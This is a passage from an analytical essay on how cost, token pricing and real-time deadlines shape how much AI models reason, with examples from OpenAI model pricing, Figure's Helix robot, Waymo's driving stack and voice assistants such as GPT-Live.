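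But the comparison is between models of different quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $1.96 per million tokens and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 15 cents, yet customers ran about 50 percent more tokens through Claude. They were probably paying for better answers, and the comparison can't show what they would have done if Claude had become cheaper. The team saw some evidence of a Jevons effect among cheap but capable models. Customers built these into more products and used longer prompts and more repetitions, but the team did not analyze whether the low prices caused this.

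*The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reported in October that a token price index from the data company Silicon Data had fallen 54 percent from its peak in late May, to less than $1 per million tokens. A second index, from the spending-management company Ramp, had fallen 48 percent since February. Businesses kept using more tokens, but according to Ramp, their spending had been flat for two months. Use was therefore growing about as fast as prices were falling. That is a much stronger response to price than the comparison between models suggested, but still too weak for the strict paradox.

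Steve Hou, head of research at Silicon Data, attributed part of the fall in prices to customers sending requests to open models instead of the most advanced ones. This shift is what we would expect if cost pressure leads customers away from the best available configuration. Hou also pointed to price cuts by AI companies. OpenRouter's Chris Clark added that long agent sessions reuse a lot of cached input, which costs less. The token count in these sessions can rise steeply because the model keeps returning to the same documents, even if it reasons no more than before.

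Reasoning models no longer necessarily cost more per token, either. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), they went from costing 83 times as much as other models to about half as much within two quarters, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. At that price, a reasoning model would cost more per request only if it used more than twice as many tokens. Long reasoning easily exceeds that, so a developer can still save money by limiting its length.

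### Two ways to make a score cheaper

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated that the cost of a fixed level of performance falls by 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. They based this on the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about $0.30 a question with an OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question.

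How fast costs fall depends on the test and on how long models have been able to reach a given score. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games. They fell at a rate of 75-fold a year when models had first reached a score, but less than 5-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range even more widely, from about 3-fold a year on a difficult mathematics test to 1,000-fold for token prices at some levels of performance.

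The cost of reaching a given score can fall because models reason less at run time or because the same reasoning becomes cheaper. Suppose a model uses 30,000 tokens to solve a problem at $10 per million tokens, for a total of 30 cents. A developer could cut this to 0.3 cents by distilling the model into one that needs only 300 tokens at the same price, with training replacing 99 percent of the written work. Better chips and software could also cut it to 0.3 cents by lowering the price to 10 cents per million tokens, while the model still writes all 30,000.

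Epoch's figure doesn't separate these possibilities. Zhu (2026) points out in *The Price of Intelligence* that the figure uses the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget that reaches each score. That combination could change from long reasoning to a quick answer, or from a large network to a small one that reasons for longer, and the series would show only a lower cost.

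Zhu's own index shows a much slower decline. It combines 21,024 posted prices with a measure of capability based on benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token, adjusted for capability, fell by about 40 percent a year. When Zhu followed the same models over time, prices fell by only 7 percent a year. The rates differ because companies kept introducing better models at prices close to those of the models they surpassed. Capability is difficult to adjust for, and other reasonable methods gave declines of between 29 and 59 percent.

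The result changes again when price is measured per completed task. Zhu multiplied each model's price per token by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tasks. One version of this index fell 38 percent a year and another rose 120 percent, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. The token counts all came from July or August 2026, so Zhu had to assume each model had used the same number in earlier months. Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result reported in an earlier version of the paper because the data did not establish it. The data also include too few of the cheapest models for the index to be evidence against Epoch's estimate.

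### Tokens and prices in OpenAI's models

Three comparisons by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, show more directly where savings came from. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall benchmark score at about 15 percent of the cost per task. Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of what Astra cost. If the two models had used the same number of tokens, Sol's lower prices would have cut the cost per task to 20 percent of Astra's, so most of the saving came from cheaper tokens.

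The remaining drop, from 20 to 15 percent, might mean that Sol used a quarter fewer tokens. It could also come from caching, because cached input costs $0.10 per million tokens with Sol and $1 with GPT-6 Astra. If cached input made up half of Astra's bill, Sol's bill would be exactly 15 percent of Astra's with the same token counts. Sol may therefore have done just as much reasoning as Astra, despite the large saving.

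A cheaper token may involve less computation. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its networks, and a lower price could reflect a smaller network, better chips or a thinner profit margin. If Sol is a smaller network, some of the computation has moved into training, as in Sardana and colleagues' scaling laws, and token counts wouldn't show that shift.

GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released in September, shows more clearly that the cost of a task can fall even when a model writes more. It cost 72 cents per task at its maximum effort setting, 31 percent less than GPT-6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026). But it wrote about 10 to 30 percent more output tokens across its effort settings, at the same price per token. The saving must therefore have come from the input, where OpenAI had halved the price of cached tokens.

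GPT-6 Astra had gone in the opposite direction earlier that month. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of coding agents and scored 2 points higher. Each token cost two and a half times as much, so the cost per task stayed about the same. If most of the tokens saved were reasoning, this is the kind of shift of work into training that the theory of amortization describes.

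In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI advertises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, which let users do more within their limits. GPT-6.2 Sol's overall score rose by 2 points, but that average hides a 14-point drop from GPT-6.1 Sol on a test of questions about code. The score fell because the newer model was more likely to leave out key facts. A habit of writing less could cause such omissions, but so could other changes in training.

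### Losses and scarce capacity

AI companies' finances give some idea of how much of a burden serving costs are. The Next Web reported in November, in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2 for every $1 of revenue. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computation during the year, which is more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

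With 1.2 billion weekly users, $10 billion a quarter comes to about 64 cents per user per week. At the illustrative price of 2 cents for 3,000 reasoning tokens, 32 answers would use that up, so a company would have an obvious reason not to give long reasoning to everyone. But at the $0.0004 it cost GPT-5.6 Luna to answer a difficult science question, the same 64 cents would pay for 1,600 answers. The pressure to limit reasoning therefore depends heavily on the model and the task, and falling prices may already have removed most of it for many everyday requests.

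OpenAI's spending also includes training new models, so a loss doesn't show that serving models caused it. The same is true of Anthropic. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter. That spending has been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Both companies might cut the cost of serving to pay for training, or accept losses on serving to attract customers.

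Investors have so far made the second course possible. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computation. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's essay, Nils Lehr raised the possibility that prices have fallen partly because AI companies sell at a loss. If so, investors are subsidizing some of today's cheap reasoning, and if they stopped, companies would have to raise prices or use less computation per request.

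Chips may be a tighter limit than money. In April 2026, Axios reported that even record investment wasn't buying enough computing capacity to meet demand. When capacity is short, long reasoning for one customer displaces other requests. But Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity by the usual measure grew 2.6-fold. Unless agents' work grew just as fast, more capacity was available for each task.

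As Erdil's estimates showed, cheaper tokens and newer chips do little to reduce delay, which OpenAI gave as its reason for shortening ChatGPT's thinking times. Market data can therefore weaken the argument from cost, but it barely affects the argument from latency.

### Counting users, requests, tokens and money

Whether reasoning is common depends on what one counts. In a hypothetical market with 95 casual users and 5 programmers, each casual user makes 20 requests a week without reasoning, each producing 300 output tokens at $1 per million tokens. Each programmer's agents make 200 requests a week with reasoning, each producing 3,000 output tokens at $10 per million. For simplicity, input is free.

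In the second year, the number of casual users doubles to 190. There are still 5 programmers, but their agents make four times as many requests.

| Unit counted | Share with reasoning, first year | Share with reasoning, second year |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 5% | 3% |
| Requests | 34% | 51% |
| Output tokens | 84% | 91% |
| Money | 98% | 99% |

In the second year, 97 percent of the users get no reasoning, and the share who get any has fallen by nearly half. An investor would still conclude that almost everyone pays for reasoning, and a platform that counts tokens would report that reasoning dominates and is still growing. The average output per request has risen by 37 percent, although no user's requests have become longer.

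The real evidence is in similarly mismatched units. OpenRouter's reasoning share is measured in tokens, Ramp's figures in money, and the figures Sam Altman gave for ChatGPT's router in users. So reasoning models could handle over half of OpenRouter's tokens in the same year that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users were choosing them.

The request is the most natural unit for comparing the served configuration with the best available one, because the provider could have used something stronger for each request. It is an imperfect unit, since a coding agent may make hundreds of requests for one job, and a single request about a medical symptom can matter more than all of them. Tokens and money are worse units, because a request without reasoning uses few tokens and costs little, so it barely affects the total.

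Averages per request don't show how reasoning is distributed across requests. OpenRouter's requests average 400 output tokens. If the visible answer takes 150 of those, the other 250 could be brief reasoning before every answer, or 2,500 tokens of reasoning before one answer in ten and none before the rest.

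## System designs with hard deadlines: robots, cars and voice assistants

A robot that has started to fall can't wait for a better answer the way a chatbot user can, and neither can a car approaching a pedestrian. How fast the surroundings change limits how long these systems can reason, and cheaper computation doesn't remove that limit.

A robot that takes 200 actions a second has 5 milliseconds for each one. At the earlier illustrative speed of 20 milliseconds a token, generating one reasoning token would take as long as four actions. Even one forward pass of a large model barely fits in 5 milliseconds. For a model with 7 billion weights of two bytes each, reading the 14 gigabytes of weights from memory takes 4.2 milliseconds at the 3.3 trillion bytes a second assumed earlier, and the low-power chips in a robot are generally slower. Any longer reasoning has to happen in advance, during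 training, or in parallel with the actions.

A configuration that misses the deadline can't be used for that action, however capable it is. Relying on a fast policy for a decision due within 5 milliseconds is therefore not excessive when judged against the best configuration the provider could have run in time. The developer still chooses how often a stronger model guides the fast policy and how much the fast policy does between those interventions.

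### A slow model that guides a fast one

Figure's *Helix* describes such a system, which controls the upper body of a humanoid robot with two networks, each running on its own chip. The slow one is a vision-language model with 7 billion weights. Seven to nine times a second, it reads a camera image, the positions of the robot's wrists and fingers, and a command in ordinary language. It condenses what matters for the task into a list of numbers, which it writes to shared memory.

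The fast network has 80 million weights. Every 5 milliseconds, it reads the newest image and the latest list of numbers from the slow model, then outputs target positions for the wrists, fingers, torso and head. It never waits for the slow model, so it uses each list for about 22 to 29 actions. Because it reads the images itself, it can adjust its grip or follow a moving object without a new list. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* also pairs an action model with a separate reasoning model.

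*Introducing Helix 02* describes Figure's newer system, which adds a third network for balance and coordination. The network has only 10 million weights and issues commands 1,000 times a second, so it has one millisecond for each. It learned from more than 1,000 hours of human movement and from practice in simulation, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. The deadline is strictest for balance, since a robot can usually stand still for a moment while it decides which shelf to put a bowl on.

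The fast network in Figure's Helix has probably cached mostly skill, because it learned by copying about 500 hours of demonstrations and gets its goal from the slow model several times a second. Figure fixed the network's size before training, though, so the limit on run time could still favor heuristics and proxies in the way Hubinger and colleagues described.

The split design lets a robot use a more capable model without slowing its control. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)*, first ran a vision-language model and an action network one after the other. Enlarging the vision-language model from 0.8 billion to 8 billion weights cut the control rate from 9.7 to 4.1 updates a second. When the two networks ran separately, the rate was 20 updates a second at every model size.

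In a simulation that kept moving while the models computed, the split system succeeded 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points more often. With 250 trials per configuration, the smallest gain is two or three trials. The largest slow model did little better than the smallest, with a success rate of 65.9 percent compared with 65.5, and a model with 4 billion weights did best. On a real robot, the split system succeeded in 23 of 24 trials and the ordinary one in 16. However, the split system also had a better method of joining successive batches of actions, and Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to that method.

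### Acting on an old message

The situation may change while the slow model computes. If Helix's slow model runs eight times a second and something changes just after it has read an image, the change can't affect its message until the following pass ends, up to 250 milliseconds later. By then, the fast network has taken 50 actions on the old message. A robot that computes actions in batches may also still be carrying out one batch while it computes the next. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) describes a robot that does this for the 80 milliseconds the computation takes.

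In *Asynchronous Robot Policies*, Dey, Van Gool and Paudel (2026) measured how such lag affects a simulated robot arm. They trained versions of a fast policy on messages of different ages, then slowed the model that supplied the messages. The table gives success rates, each from 500 trials.

| Oldest message in training | Slow model keeps pace | 2.5 messages a second | One message every 2 seconds |
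|---|---|---|---|
| Always current | 81.8% | 23.5% | 2.0% |
| 8 steps old | 79.5% | 56.8% | 5.0% |
| 40 steps old | 85.2% | 84.8% | 81.8% |
| 80 steps old | 81.0% | 87.5% | 86.5% |

A policy trained only on current messages failed almost completely when messages arrived late, but training on old messages nearly eliminated the problem. Figure similarly offsets the two networks' inputs during training to match the delay on the real robot.

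But the instruction stayed the same throughout each trial, so even an old message described the right goal. The fast policy may have learned to use the message as a reminder of the task and to rely on the camera for everything that changes. Dey and colleagues suspect that the slow model also learned to produce messages that stay valid for longer. The result doesn't show how the policy would behave if the goal changed. Training a policy to tolerate old messages might make it slower to respond to a new goal.

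They did test changes that the fast policy could detect with its own vision. When the gripper came within 10 centimeters of an object, the simulation moved the object 5 centimeters sideways. The split system succeeded in 51.5 percent of these trials, compared with 9.5 percent for a similar system whose actions had to wait for the large model. Without the disturbance, the rates were 89.4 and 83.2 percent. The fast policy's vision therefore helped a great deal, but moving the object still lowered the split system's success rate by about 38 percentage points.

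Consulting the slow model more often doesn't always help. *When to Ask for Help* (Zhang, 2026) analyzed 929 recorded runs of a robot system whose slow part is a language model. The robot averaged 12.3 steps between consultations in failed runs and 9.8 in successful ones. But on long tasks, successful runs went slightly longer between consultations than failed ones, so the age of the robot's plan doesn't fully explain the failures.

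Zhang also had a vision-language model rewrite a fast policy's instructions in simulation. Success averaged 43 percent across several versions of this setup, compared with 58 percent for the fast policy alone. On a second set of tasks, rewriting lowered success by 42 percentage points. When the system could undo a rewrite that hadn't helped, it succeeded in 48 of 100 trials, the same as the fast policy alone. A slow supervisor limits reliance on cached behavior only if its advice is good and the fast policy can use it.

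### Distilled drivers and the burning car

At 20 milliseconds per token, a model would take six seconds to generate 300 reasoning tokens. A car traveling at 30 meters a second covers 180 meters in that time. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains how the company, which operates driverless taxis, does much of the computation beforehand. Waymo trains large teacher models to produce safe, comfortable driving, but they are too big to run in the car, so it distills them into smaller student models that can drive in real time.

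Detailed maps are another form of precomputation. Having the layout of the road in advance leaves more of the car's run-time computation for what is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

Waymo's car also has a fast part and a slow part. The fast part is a network that combines camera, laser and radar data for quick reactions. The slow part is a vision-language model that interprets unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand at a collision. Waymo calls such models "too slow for real-time control" and uses them to supply hints. A separate safety system checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it.

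Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. If the lane beside it is clear, a path past the fire might pass a check for collisions and traffic violations. The habit of continuing through open lanes is useful nearly everywhere, but it would be wrong here. The vision-language model can recognize the fire and prompt the car to turn around or take another route. A fast check can enforce known rules, but this case also requires understanding why the usual behavior is unsafe.

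Waymo reported in 2025 that, over more than 100 million driverless miles, its cars had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. Evidently, cars can rely heavily on precomputed behavior and still drive safely. But neither account includes figures on how often the vision-language model changes the car's course or the safety system blocks a path, so it is unclear how much of the safety comes from the distilled driver and how much from the systems that correct it.

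### Voice assistants

People in conversation usually reply within a fraction of a second. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, describe how OpenAI designed ChatGPT Voice to match that pace. Its voice model, GPT-Live, listens and speaks at the same time. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the model chooses many times a second whether to speak, listen, pause or use a tool. It can pass harder questions to another model, initially GPT-5.5, and keep talking while the other model works.

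Uberti and Malkani write that the voice model "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response", so the engineers adjusted the background model's reasoning effort and output limits to get results sooner, much as OpenAI had shortened ChatGPT's default thinking times. They also saved time without affecting reasoning, for example by having the background model process the conversation before the first difficult question arrived.

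The design still gives users access to more reasoning than a voice model alone would. Users can choose Instant, Medium or High. The background model is GPT-5.5 Thinking at Medium and High, and GPT-5.5 Instant at Instant. The smaller voice model that free users get also relies on GPT-5.5 Instant, so passing a question to the background model doesn't always lead to long reasoning.

An earlier voice model, GPT-Realtime-2, answers more accurately when it takes longer to respond. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) lists five effort levels, with low as the default to reduce delay. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that the model takes 1.12 seconds to respond at minimal effort and 2.33 seconds at high effort. Its score on Big Bench Audio, a test of reasoning about spoken questions, rises from 71.8 to 96.6 percent. Developers can have the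 model fill the pause with a phrase such as "let me check that", so a conversational deadline is easier to extend than the deadline for keeping a robot upright.

In GPT-Live, the fast model also determines when to involve the slow one, so a question that only seems routine may never reach the better model. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) states that delegated work reflects the safety training of the model that does it. Separate checks run while the voice model speaks and can steer or interrupt it. OpenAI ran its safety tests with delegation available, as in the product, so the results don't show how the voice model would behave on its own.

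*EchoChain* (Modi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested voice models by interrupting their replies with new information that changed the reasons for the answer. In one example, the user mentioned having to avoid caffeine, and the assistant acknowledged this but still recommended a caffeinated drink. None of the models passed more than half the tests. Across 48 conversations and four models, the researchers counted 92 failures with interruptions and 55 when the same conversations ran without them.

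The researchers designed the benchmark to collect failures and selected conversations that an automated check had flagged. This makes the pass rates lower than they would be in ordinary use and may exaggerate the effect of interruptions. The study also predates GPT-Live. It still shows that a model can mention a new reason without changing what it is already doing, as Liu and colleagues' household agent did when it named the right place for a phone and used the wrong one. There is no evidence in either case that the model valued the old course of action for its own sake.

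### What faster hardware changes

Faster hardware can let a large model meet a deadline it used to miss. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) estimates that, in one setup, a robot's vision-language model could run 301 times a second. Each pass would take 3.3 milliseconds, which is within the 5 milliseconds available for each action. But if each reasoning token took as long as one pass, 3,000 tokens would still take about 10 seconds. The study also considers running the model only 10 times a second, which frees computing capacity for the action network.

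Zhang gives a formula for how often consulting the slow model is worthwhile. If the current plan is equally likely to fail at any step, and stays failed until the next consultation, the best number of actions between consultations is

k* = √(2 × c / (w × π))

where c is the cost of a consultation, w the cost of each action taken on a failed plan, and π the chance at each step that the plan fails. Suppose a consultation costs as much as ten actions on a failed plan, and the plan fails once in 500 steps on average. The best interval is then 100 actions, or half a second at 200 actions a second. If better hardware makes consultations four times cheaper, the best interval falls to 50 actions. It never reaches zero while a consultation costs anything.

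Developers can also use a faster chip to run a larger slow model at the same rate. The fast policy then acts on each message for as long as before, but the message may reflect a better understanding of the scene.
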